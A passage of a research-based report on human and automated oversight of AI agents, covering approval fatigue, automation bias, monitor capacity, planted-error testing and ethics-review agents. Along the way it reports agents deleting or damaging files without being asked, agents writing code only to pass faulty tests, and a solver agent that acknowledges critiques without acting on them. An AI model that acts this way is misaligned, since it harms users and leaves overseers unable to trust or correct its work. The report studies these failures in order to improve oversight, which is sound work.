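*Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. If so, a tool that infers what the user wants from past approvals could get it wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its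 effect on the files. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script permits whatever code the script contains.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. An AI model graded the harm in each session on Anthropic's ten-point scale. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action, such as deleting live data, that scored at least 7 and that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users choose their own mode and may choose differently for riskier work. Both figures are also shares of flagged sessions, so they do not show how often serious harm occurs in ordinary use.

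### What weak checks do to a long run

The cumulative-risk formula used earlier for checkpoints shows how much a low detection rate could matter:

1 − [*p*^*L* + (1 − *p*^*L*)*q*]^*k*.

The same 100-unit task has *p* = 0.95, *L* = 13 and *k* = 8. If each checkpoint corrects faulty stretches with probability *q* = 0.136, as the testers did, the term in brackets is 0.513 + 0.487 × 0.136, or about 0.580. Its eighth power is about 0.013, so the risk that at least one checkpoint leaves an error in place is at most 98.7%.

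| Detection rate used for *q* | Upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|
| 0 (no correction at all) | 99.5% |
| 0.136 (Anthropic's testers) | 98.7% |
| 0.89 (auto mode) | 35.6% |
| 0.99 (the value in the earlier example) | 3.8% |

Eight checks as weak as the testers' barely improve on no checks. This calculation is illustrative and doesn't predict how any real pipeline would perform. The testers and auto mode had to block one obviously dangerous command, whereas *q* is the probability of finding and correcting whatever has gone wrong in a stretch of work. Even after a command is blocked, the work still has to be done properly. The formula also assumes *q* is the same in every situation, but 13.6% is an average that includes the much lower rate late in long sessions.

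In the model, a checkpoint also never damages correct work, although Li and colleagues note that people checking AI output sometimes turn right answers into wrong ones. The results are upper bounds, so the actual risk could be much lower, especially if the agents are more reliable than *p* = 0.95.

### Combining people with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the gap between two average scores divided by how widely the scores vary.

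People and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI to begin with (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the review shows the contrast, using the same interface and an AI with the same accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
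| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. This differs from a gate where either the person or the software can block an action, because a careless reviewer there cannot overrule the software's block.

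Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update on generative AI, covered 420 papers and found the same pattern. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53, but in the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, they fell 0.35 short of the better of the two. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but that finding is exploratory, and those experiments may have differed in other ways. AI agents also carried out the review, with only small checks by the researchers.

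Neither review measured how well supervisors catch the mistakes of agents at work, but they show that a human decision-maker does not necessarily improve on a good system.

### Automation bias and its opposite

One reason for the losses may be automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms, overlooking problems that the system does not flag and acting on its advice when that advice is wrong. A caseworker who looks only at claims marked "uncertain" risks the first error, and one who signs a confident but mistaken refusal makes the second.

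An AI system's errors can mislead even expert reviewers. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience, even though they could see the images for themselves.

But people do not always defer to automated systems. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, found no evidence that judges rely too heavily on automated risk assessments. In one study it cites, by Stevenson and Doleac, the influence of the recommendations declined over time. Judges may be unusual, because their profession expects and authorizes them to reach their own decisions. A caseworker who rejected every proposal would also reject the good ones, so an agency needs to measure both how many wrong refusals its caseworkers stop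 and how many correct decisions they overturn.

### Rules that assume people can do the job

Legislators often require human oversight without evidence that it will work. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Some of these policies restricted decisions made solely by a machine, as the GDPR does. Canada required a person to make the final decision when federal agencies used high-risk systems, and Washington State required "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that used facial recognition.

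Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them. Second, the policies give agencies a reason to adopt systems they might otherwise have rejected. The presence of a reviewer creates a false sense of security and can shift blame for failures onto the reviewer.

Green would move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. It would then publish the justification, and could not use the system until the public had reviewed and approved it. For the benefits pipeline, the agency would have to show how many wrong refusals caseworkers catch, not just state that they approve every refusal.

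This would slow adoption, and a public review could still approve a bad system. The evidence Green surveyed also predates today's agents and concerns algorithms that advise officials, such as risk scores. Newer experiments suggest that reviewers can do considerably better when they see better information. These results support Green's demand for evidence more than they support giving up on reviewers.

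### Three ways to involve a person

Laws and companies often treat "a human in the loop" as one thing, although the person's influence varies greatly. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sorts arrangements by how far a person's answers can change the result. It uses the oracle machine from the theory of computation, which can pause to query an outside source, in this case a person. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different results, and simply stopping the machine does not count.

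- In *trivial monitoring*, the machine asks no real queries, and the person can only let it continue or stop it.
- In an *endpoint action*, the machine asks one real query after finishing its own work, and the person's answer becomes the result.
- In an *involved interaction*, the machine asks several real queries, possibly with no fixed limit, and continues working between the answers.

A route planner could offer a driver one route to accept or reject, several routes to choose from, or a series of questions about the trip as it plans. In the benefits pipeline, a caseworker who can only approve or stop a refusal is doing trivial monitoring, even though the letter cannot go out without her. Choosing between an award, a refusal and a request for more documents is an endpoint action. If the evidence agent asks her whether the extra €1,200 is back pay and uses her answer to recalculate the income,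 she is involved in the work itself.

Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction where possible, meaning that the machine asks a person questions before it finishes. The questions show part of how the machine is reaching its result and let the person correct it earlier. This can also be easier for the person, because twenty yes-or-no questions are manageable, while a final list covering every combination of answers would have more than a million entries.

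However, more questions do not guarantee more control. When a user rejects an action in Claude Code, the agent can look for another way to do the task, so a session with dozens of approval requests contains many real queries. Anthropic's testers did worst in those long sessions. Chiodo and colleagues themselves warn that many small interactions can hide superficial engagement. The back-pay question is useful because it concerns a specific fact that the caseworker can check on the payslip.

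#### Where the arrangement can fail

The same paper divides failures into five categories. A fatal crash in March 2018 illustrates them. An Uber test car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with an employee at the wheel who was supposed to intervene when necessary. The software detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept misclassifying her, and it warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone.

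| Where the failure lies | In the Uber crash | A parallel in the benefits pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | The software could not classify a jaywalking pedestrian | The evidence agent counts back pay as regular income |
| The process | The warning came too late, and the driver's task was unrealistic | The caseworker has too many refusals to check |
| The interface | The set-up made it possible to watch a video at the wheel | The screen shows "income above limit" but no payslip |
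| The person | The driver was not paying attention | The caseworker trusts the summary |
| Outside pressures | The law held the driver liable, but not the company | The March deadline discourages careful review |

The likely failures depend on how the person is involved. Trivial monitoring is especially prone to inattention and automation bias because the person has little to do. An endpoint action depends heavily on how clearly the machine presents its result. An involved interaction can exhaust the person or leave roles unclear. These categories come from ethics consultations with start-ups and from earlier research, so they help an investigator decide where to look for failures but do not show how common each one is.

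### What a reviewer needs

*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), a report on a 2025 research seminar, lists four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer needs access to the relevant knowledge, the power to change the outcome, the self-control to act on their own judgement, and intentions that fit the job. The report also discusses time and resources, which a reviewer needs to make use of the other four.

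Reviewers need practice as well as documents. Li and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation takes away routine practice and leaves people with the hardest cases. A caseworker who reads only the pipeline's summaries may gradually get worse at reading payslips. The agency could keep her in practice by having her decide some claims from the original documents before she sees the pipeline's answer.

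A formal power to intervene may be of little use if it takes effect slowly or people are afraid to use it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The EDPS says reviewers may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to be right.

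Human reviewers are often limited most by time. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity each week on its most-used internal platform, and people review about 50. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that needed human review, reviewing them all at that pace would take nearly two years. Reid and colleagues call the general problem oversight saturation, and warn that it can exist long before it leads to a visible failure.

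Reviewers are also less motivated when they have other goals. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before a run, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. But they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This saves time, but Vaid's cheating experiments showed that agents sometimes write code just to pass a faulty test.

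People can review well under other conditions. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports that in one working agent system, people looking at the output as a user would see it caught about 70% of 22 incidents. Tests and automated checks caught almost none of the errors that looked plausible. The people were judging a finished product, which may be easier than judging a command before it runs. But detection took between 13 hours and 60 days, which may be acceptable for a poor summary but could be too late for a household that has stopped receiving housing benefit.

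### Asking less often

Sending fewer approval requests is an obvious remedy if the requests wear people out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. Each routine request leaves less attention for a dangerous one, so escalating more actions can make oversight worse. These results come from modelling and did not involve human reviewers.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a way to reduce approval requests. The 113 participants, who did not work in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or rejected every action. Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private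 information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

The people who reviewed every action approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones. Standing rules cut the average number of approval requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of overreaching actions blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

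Reducing requests may still help in other settings, since a day of 18 actions may be too short to cause the fatigue that seemed to affect Anthropic's testers after 50 requests. Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison. Still, the result suggests that a rule helps most when it settles the decision in advance. "Never refuse a claim because a document is missing" protects claimants even when the caseworker is tired, while the protection from "ask me first" depends on how carefully the caseworker reads the request.

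Other kinds of oversight may reduce the attention people give to approval requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt when needed review its approval requests less closely. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited the agent's actions. The study recommends letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones, and making mistakes easy to undo.

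Having people review plans is another way to ask for their approval less often. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, but Anthropic did not plant errors in the plans, so this figure does not show how many faulty plans people catch.

### Showing better evidence

Changing what reviewers see has produced more encouraging results. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that can look harmless on their own. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies detailed invoice rows into a file and asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient is allowed and the filename is ordinary, so the reviewer must know where the file's contents came from to recognise the problem.

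Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
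| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to its evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but the difference between the last two interfaces could be due to chance. Reviewers needed about twice as long with both interfaces as with the short description, and more effort. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, they approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface.

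The evidence has to be independent of the agent under review. In this design, separate software records what the agent did and traces where each file came from, without using the agent's own account. In another test, that software detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so a reviewer who relied only on its summaries would get no warning about the rest.

The earlier approval example used invented values of 1 for a correct refusal and −20 for a wrong one, and assumed that one proposed refusal in ten is wrong. Under those assumptions, the approval rates for the short description would give the benefits agency an average of −0.28 per claim, so it would do better to leave every claim open. The approval rates for the linked evidence would give it an average of +0.29.

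Real reviewers would probably do worse than these volunteers. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which gave the volunteers a reason to stay alert. Even with the short description, they caught 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers, who each saw one dangerous command in a session. The tasks also differed, so the rarity of dangerous commands may not fully explain the gap.

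### Planting errors to measure the reviewer

Planted errors can measure how well both human reviewers and automated checkpoints catch mistakes. Pistillo and colleagues point to two established uses of this method. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds. Clinical laboratories have to process samples whose known results are withheld from them, alongside real patients' samples.

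AI companies have begun to test their automated monitors in this way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no comparable published test of their human reviewers. They propose planting flaws in agents' work and reporting the share that both the monitors and the human reviewers miss. For major decisions, they would also plant flawed proposals and count how many of them people override.

The benefits agency could add invented claims to the caseworker's queue, each with a planted error such as back pay counted as regular income, a forged payslip or a misread tenancy agreement. The software would have to keep these claims from reaching the action agent, so that no letter went out even if she approved one. If she caught 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. The agency should also count how often she rejects correct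 refusals.

Planted errors show only how well reviewers catch the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant, and reviewers may be more careful when they suspect a test. The agency could reduce the second problem by planting errors without notice throughout the year and at different times of day. It could then compare the caseworker's first ten decisions with her last ten, and shorten her review sessions if the last ten are worse.

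## Whether an ethics agent can replace human review

If people approve most of what an agent proposes, an agency might reasonably ask whether software could do the ethical review instead. The benefits pipeline already has an ethics agent that checks every proposed refusal without fatigue. It found nothing wrong in the back-pay case, but a hurried caseworker reading the same summary would probably have found nothing wrong either.

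"Review" covers three jobs: finding issues, such as a payment stopped for a family already behind on rent; recommending what to do about them; and authorising the action, which means deciding, with the authority to do so, that it may go ahead. An agent could be good at one of these jobs and unfit for another, and most of the published evidence concerns finding issues or making recommendations.

### How developers build ethics agents

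The simplest ethics agent is an ordinary language model with instructions to criticise. *EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) describes one for social scientists preparing to apply to a research ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board), which decides whether a study involving people may go ahead. The researcher enters a field, a country and a proposal. Software adds a long prompt and sends everything to Claude Sonnet 4, which returns a report in 30 to 60 seconds. The prompt lists principles that every proposal must meet, such as informed consent, and others that apply only where relevant, such as care with people who have suffered trauma. The report lists problems by priority, with suggested remedies and a risk score from 1 to 5.

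A critic given only general principles may miss local rules. Developers can add retrieval, in which software searches a store of rules and past decisions and gives the model the relevant passages. *Chat-IRB?*, an interview about language models built for ethics boards, describes uses ranging from summarizing applications to prompting a board to justify a decision that departs from its precedents. This could make decisions more consistent but could also repeat old mistakes. Grohmann gives the example of a medical committee whose bias against interview-based research would carry over to any system trained on its decisions.

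Several agents can also debate a case from different ethical outlooks, and a prompt of a couple of sentences is enough to give an agent an outlook. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* used two such prompts in a 2026 experiment on agents' behaviour: one to maximise overall welfare, even if that meant being flexible about rules, and one to follow the rules whatever the outcome. If a family in arrears owed the benefits agency money, an agent with the welfare prompt might postpone collecting it, while one with the rules prompt would collect on schedule.

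In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), agents with different personas exchange ideas, answer questions and write reviews to help groups of people think through ethical problems, and the people remain in the discussion. Early testers disliked it when the agents suddenly posted large volumes of text. Debate among agents alone has other weaknesses. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* warns of premature consensus, ignored corrections and unsupported confidence. If the agents all run on one model, they could also share a blind spot despite their different prompts.

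The developer decides what happens when the ethics agent objects to a decision. The objection might serve only as advice, or the agent might escalate the case to a person, block the action, or replace the decision with its own.

### MALEA's four agents

Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI based Systems*, built a system called MALEA that drafts ethics requirements for new software. It works from a description of the planned software, before anyone has built it:

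1. The requirements engineer agent drafts at least five requirements on transparency, fairness and data, with criteria for testing whether the software meets them.
2. The quality assurance agent looks for defects such as vague wording or two demands in one requirement. The engineer agent revises the draft and sends it back.
3. The ethics advocate agent criticises the draft on behalf of each group with a stake in the software, using a list of values that includes explainability, accessibility and privacy. It has to name specific groups, so "all ages" is not acceptable. The engineer agent revises again.
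4. The documentation assistant agent lists the final requirements without commenting on them.

Each critic signals approval with a fixed sentence. But a controller ends the discussion after both critics have responded twice, because the models otherwise keep raising minor faults without agreeing on a version. A finished draft may therefore still have unresolved objections.

Yamani and colleagues tested MALEA on two applications, a detector of fake reviews in Arabic and a translator for Saudi Sign Language. For each, they interviewed one researcher who knew the project, using a set of ethics cards to draw out requirements. Each interview lasted about half an hour. They then counted how many of these requirements appeared in MALEA's output and in the output of a single prompt to the same model, Gemini 1.5 Flash.

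| Application | Requirements from the interview | Covered by a single prompt | Covered by MALEA | Relevant extras found only by the single prompt | Relevant extras found only by MALEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-review detector | 8 | 6 (75%) | 7 (87.5%) | 4 | 4 |
| Sign-language translator | 13 | 8 (61.5%) | 7 (53.8%) | 1 | 12 |
| Both | 21 | 14 (66.7%) | 14 (66.7%) | 5 | 16 |

The paper's conclusion gives overall coverage of 81% for MALEA and 75% for the single prompt, but those figures count an interview requirement more than once if several generated requirements match it. If each interview requirement is counted only once, the two methods covered the same number. MALEA's advantage was in its additional requirements, such as an incident response plan and a way for users to opt out.

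Both methods missed the basic requirement that people who appear in the translator's development data sign a consent form. MALEA also omitted a requirement that the app tell users it sends their videos to the cloud, even though its prompt named privacy. Results also vary between runs. One run of the single prompt produced a requirement for training videos of women wearing hijabs and niqabs, which matters for a sign-language app in Saudi Arabia, but a repeat did not do so consistently.

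The test measures overlap with one person's incomplete list, and it used a model that is now several generations old. But it shows that an AI's list of ethical concerns can be long, specific and relevant and still leave out consent.

### AI and research ethics boards

Research ethics boards are a useful comparison for the benefits agency because they also apply written standards to many individual cases. Some already use AI before the formal review. The board at App State, a US university, says over 80% of applications need edits, and in June 2025 the university launched an AI tool that checks drafts for inconsistencies and unclear passages. Northeastern University's *Leveraging AI for Easier IRB Submissions* gives researchers a prompt for checking their documents with Claude before submitting them to the board.

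The quality of such tools varies. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* cites a preliminary review of 42 applications for preparing ethics submissions. Only four had any training for this task, and only five could describe what a board does, what it usually reviews and what informed consent normally requires.

Most published accuracy figures come from older models. *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4 and GPT-4o extracted key information from Japanese clinical research documents, with ten trials per task. GPT-4o's description of the research objectives and background was fully correct in 80% of trials, compared with 30% for GPT-4. Both scored 100% on the study design and on the risks and benefits to participants.

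The prompt greatly affected consistency. A customised prompt produced the same two benefits to participants every time, while a standard prompt produced between three and eight. The longer lists included the protection of personal information, which is a duty of the researchers rather than a benefit of taking part.

These scores measure whether the model could find what a document said. Fukataki and colleagues did not ask whether the risks were acceptable. They used one assessor and made no comparison with a human board. An ethics agent in the benefits pipeline could score 100% on such a test by accurately reporting that the file records an income of €2,600.

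Grohmann's test of EthicAlly comes closer to testing judgement. Another model, ChatGPT-4o, wrote 25 fictional research proposals, each with a specified ethical problem, and was told to hide some of the problems as if to deceive a committee. EthicAlly identified the intended problem in 24 of the proposals. In one, a surgeon planned to interview patients on the surgeon's own ward, with written consent and a promise that refusing would not affect their care. EthicAlly gave this proposal the highest risk score because patients who depend on a doctor may not feel free to refuse.

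In the one case EthicAlly missed, the proposal offered homeless people incentives to join the labour market. Grohmann saw this as an attempt to impose a norm on them, while EthicAlly assessed the plan as harmless. Grohmann concedes that many human reviewers would agree with EthicAlly, so it is hard to say which of the two was wrong. The test also does not show how often EthicAlly raises false alarms, and an AI may find problems written by another AI more easily than those in real applications. Grohmann, who heads an ethics committee, intends EthicAlly to help researchers prepare, not to replace the committee.

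*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tests newer models on scientific peer review, a related kind of judgement. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 300 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. All three distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones, but none reproduced the difference in human ratings between papers accepted for a talk and those accepted for a poster. The models more often criticised missing comparisons with earlier methods, while people more often raised the cost of computation. If ethical review works similarly, an ethics agent could agree with people about most cases but raise different concerns.

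### Advice that people like

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) compared GPT-4's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. They used 20 dilemmas from the column, all published after the model's release, and gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it could imitate his style.

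In a 2023 pilot study, 187 people, including business students, ethics academics, and clergy, judged the advice without knowing who or what had written it. Participants who rated pieces of advice separately found the two sources about equally useful, but those who had to choose between them preferred GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so the figure is consistent with no preference.

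The main experiment, with 642 members of the public, tested how much the source mattered:

| What participants knew | Chose the AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only, before seeing any advice | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice and their sources | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 53.7% |

The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% may partly reflect a change in the question. Participants who had not seen the advice said which source they would prefer, while those who had seen it said which piece of advice was more useful. The smaller effect of naming the source does not have this problem.

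People may rate advice highly because it is fluent or tells them what they hoped to hear. Newer models than GPT-4 may well get higher ratings, but those ratings would not show that the advice was right. Participants were also judging advice to a stranger who had written to a newspaper, and nobody asked the other people in each dilemma how the advice would have affected them. In the benefits pipeline, the caseworker might find the ethics agent's advice very useful even though the claimant loses her home.

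### Where doctors disagree and models do not

Some moral questions have no agreed answer to compare an agent's answer with. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) studied such questions in medicine in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*. A language model drafted dilemmas from cases in the medical literature, each with two medically reasonable options. Physicians rejected more than half of the drafts they reviewed and edited about half of the 50 that remained. Two physicians approved each of the 50. In one, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. Twenty-five US-based physicians chose an option in every case, and 12 language models each answered every case ten times.

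The physicians were often divided. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option. A typical model, by contrast, gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and its answers were no less consistent where the physicians disagreed most. Yet the models' written explanations usually discussed the values on both sides, so a caseworker reading one explanation might not guess that the model would reach the same conclusion almost every time.

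Chandak and colleagues also estimated how much weight each decision-maker gave to four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. They marked each option +1 for a value it promotes, −1 for one it violates and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the second option's mark from the first's gives a difference Δ for each value in each case. They then found the weights *w* that best explain the choices:

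ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *w*_A Δ_A + *w*_B Δ_B + *w*_N Δ_N + *w*_J Δ_J

Here *p* is the share of answers that favour the first option. If someone repeatedly chooses options that override patients' wishes, the weight for autonomy is low. The last step converts the four weights into shares that add up to 100%.

The physicians as a group gave autonomy a share of 43.7%. Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the range found among individual physicians. The other four (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro) gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8%. These percentages depend partly on which physicians marked the options. When other physicians marked them again, the highest-ranked value changed for half of the models, although mostly the same models remained furthest from the physicians.

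A model within the physicians' range still has its own priorities. A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can seek a second opinion, but a hospital that gives every patient the same model's advice removes some of the variety among doctors. The models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did, so a panel of models could show a caseworker that a case is contested. Somebody would still have to choose the models and decide what to do when they disagree, and Chandak and colleagues point out that these are value judgements too.

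### Whether other agents act on the critique

An ethics agent that advises other agents helps only if they change what they do. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, measured this with 4,181 competition mathematics problems, whose known answers show whether a critique was right. They compared two arrangements of agents, all running on gpt-oss-120b. In one, a pipeline, one agent planned, another solved the problem, and a specialised reviewer sent back comments. In the other, an open discussion, three agents criticised a shared answer and had to approve it unanimously before submitting it.

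| | Pipeline with a reviewer | Open discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful critiques that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Correct answers kept despite a false warning | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline's reviewer was right more often, but the solver usually kept its original answer. In one run, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer and the pipeline submitted the old one. The solver's tendency to keep its answer also had a benefit, since the pipeline rejected more of the false warnings.

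When Yang and colleagues made the solver explicitly acknowledge each critique, the share of useful critiques that changed the answer fell from 33.6% to 17.5%, and the share of problems solved fell to 82.5%. Apparently the solver could comply by acknowledging a critique without changing its answer. Putting the critique directly into the solver's working context raised the share of problems solved to 86.3%, although useful critiques still changed the answer less often than in the original pipeline.

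The exact rates probably don't carry over to ethics. A mathematical answer is right or wrong, so Yang and colleagues could identify the useful critiques. Nobody can tell as clearly whether it is right to object that a refusal is too harsh, and a high rate of change would not be a good result if the objections were bad. The two arrangements also differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't establish that open discussion itself caused the difference.

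The distinction between finding a problem and fixing it does carry over, and an organisation has to measure both. The benefits agency should count how often an objection changes the proposed decision, and have people judge a sample of the changes. A log entry that the assessment agent "considered the fairness concerns" would be weak evidence that it had fixed the problem.

### Giving the agent power to overrule

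The obvious remedy for ignored advice is to make it binding. Ali (2026) tested this in *Who May Overrule the Agent?* with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral Small 24B. One agent proposed one of seven options. It had to rule out any that broke a rule protecting one party, then choose the best remaining option for everyone. A reviewer with the same information recommended keeping or changing the proposal.

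When the reviewer had broad authority, its recommendation became the decision. On one set of tasks, reviewers using either model replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones. Ali then applied an "evidence gate" to the same recommendations. To overrule a proposal, the reviewer had to record which protective rule the proposal broke and name a replacement that complied, and software checked both claims. With the gate, the reviewer overruled no correct proposals and replaced as many rule-breaking proposals with the best option as it had with broad authority.

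But the gate also blocked improvements to proposals that broke no rule and were merely not the best. On a second set of tasks, about choosing public projects, this cost was large. Whether a gate is worth having therefore depends on how often the first agent is right:

Δ = π_C δ_C + π_V δ_V + π_U δ_U

Here Δ is the change in the share of best decisions when the gate replaces broad authority. The terms π_C, π_V and π_U are the proportions of proposals that are correct, that violate the rule, and that are allowed but not the best, and each δ is the gate's effect on that group. For Mistral on the public projects, the three effects were +40.6, 0 and −87.5 percentage points. With equal numbers of each kind of proposal, the gate lowers the share of best decisions by 15.6 points. If 90% of proposals are correct and the rest are split evenly between the other two kinds, it raises the share by about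 32 points.

Ali also let the reviewers choose explicitly between keeping a proposal, replacing it and escalating it. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals but left 19 of 48 violations in place. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones. Neither model escalated in 288 reviews. The instructions reserved escalation for comparisons the reviewer could not verify, and the tasks supplied all the facts, so never escalating may have been reasonable. Larger models might also do much better. Still, the benefits agency should not rely on its ethics agent to decide when a person is needed. The escalation triggers in the agency's agenda, such as a sudden jump in recorded income, should apply whether or not the ethics agent flags a problem.

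### The case for substitution

An ethics agent can check every case against the whole list of principles at any hour. At EthicAlly's speed, it would review the agency's 60 daily refusals in an hour or less, while a caseworker spending seven and a half minutes on each would need the whole day. It would also treat similar cases more consistently than human reviewers do. Fukataki and colleagues note that some Japanese review boards write detailed comments while others write little more than "no issues".

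An ethics agent would not have to be perfect to improve on human review, because human reviewers are unreliable too. Reviewers of coding agents missed most of the dangerous commands they saw, and *Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) cites evidence that human grading varies with fatigue and the time of day. The paper, which concerns applications to a student research programme, argues that the fair comparison is between the old process run only by people and a new one in which people check the AI's scores.

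The argument for letting agents find issues is strong, because a caseworker can review an extra objection in a few minutes, and missing a real one could lead to a family losing its home. The main danger is that she stops looking for problems when the ethics agent reports none. She could record her own concerns before seeing the agent's, at least in a sample of cases. Comparing the two lists would also show what each of them misses.

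### Shared errors and missing facts

An ethics agent may share the biases of the agents it reviews. In a simulation of scientific publishing, *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers gave higher scores to papers written by AI and lower scores to some human papers about the limitations of a method or technology. If the assessment agent and the ethics agent run on similar models, the ethics agent may find a well-written refusal more convincing than it should. Using a different company's model would probably help, but models from different companies also share some errors.

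A better model does not solve the separate problem of missing facts. If nobody has recorded that a claimant stopped buying medicine in order to pay the rent, an ethics agent can't take it into account, and neither can a caseworker who reads only the file. Asking the claimant could fill the gap, and an agent could send the question. Missing facts are therefore a reason to contact the people affected, but they don't justify preferring a human reviewer who never speaks to them.

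### Disagreement and authority

Reasonable people disagree about how much hardship should excuse a debt to the public. A model can describe the disagreement, but when it picks an answer, it applies one side's priorities to every claimant. The agency's leadership would also be choosing a side if it wrote a rule, but it has legal authority to do so, and courts and voters can challenge its decisions. Neither the model nor the company that trained it has that authority in a dispute about housing benefit.

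Advarra's *New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific Guidance in Research Oversight*, a summary of work by Hosseini and colleagues, says that value-laden, context-sensitive reasoning cannot be delegated to algorithms. That seems too strong, because software can apply a value judgement that the leadership has already made, such as a ruling on how to handle unclear claims near the deadline. But if the leadership delegates the choice of which values to apply, it gives up some of its authority.

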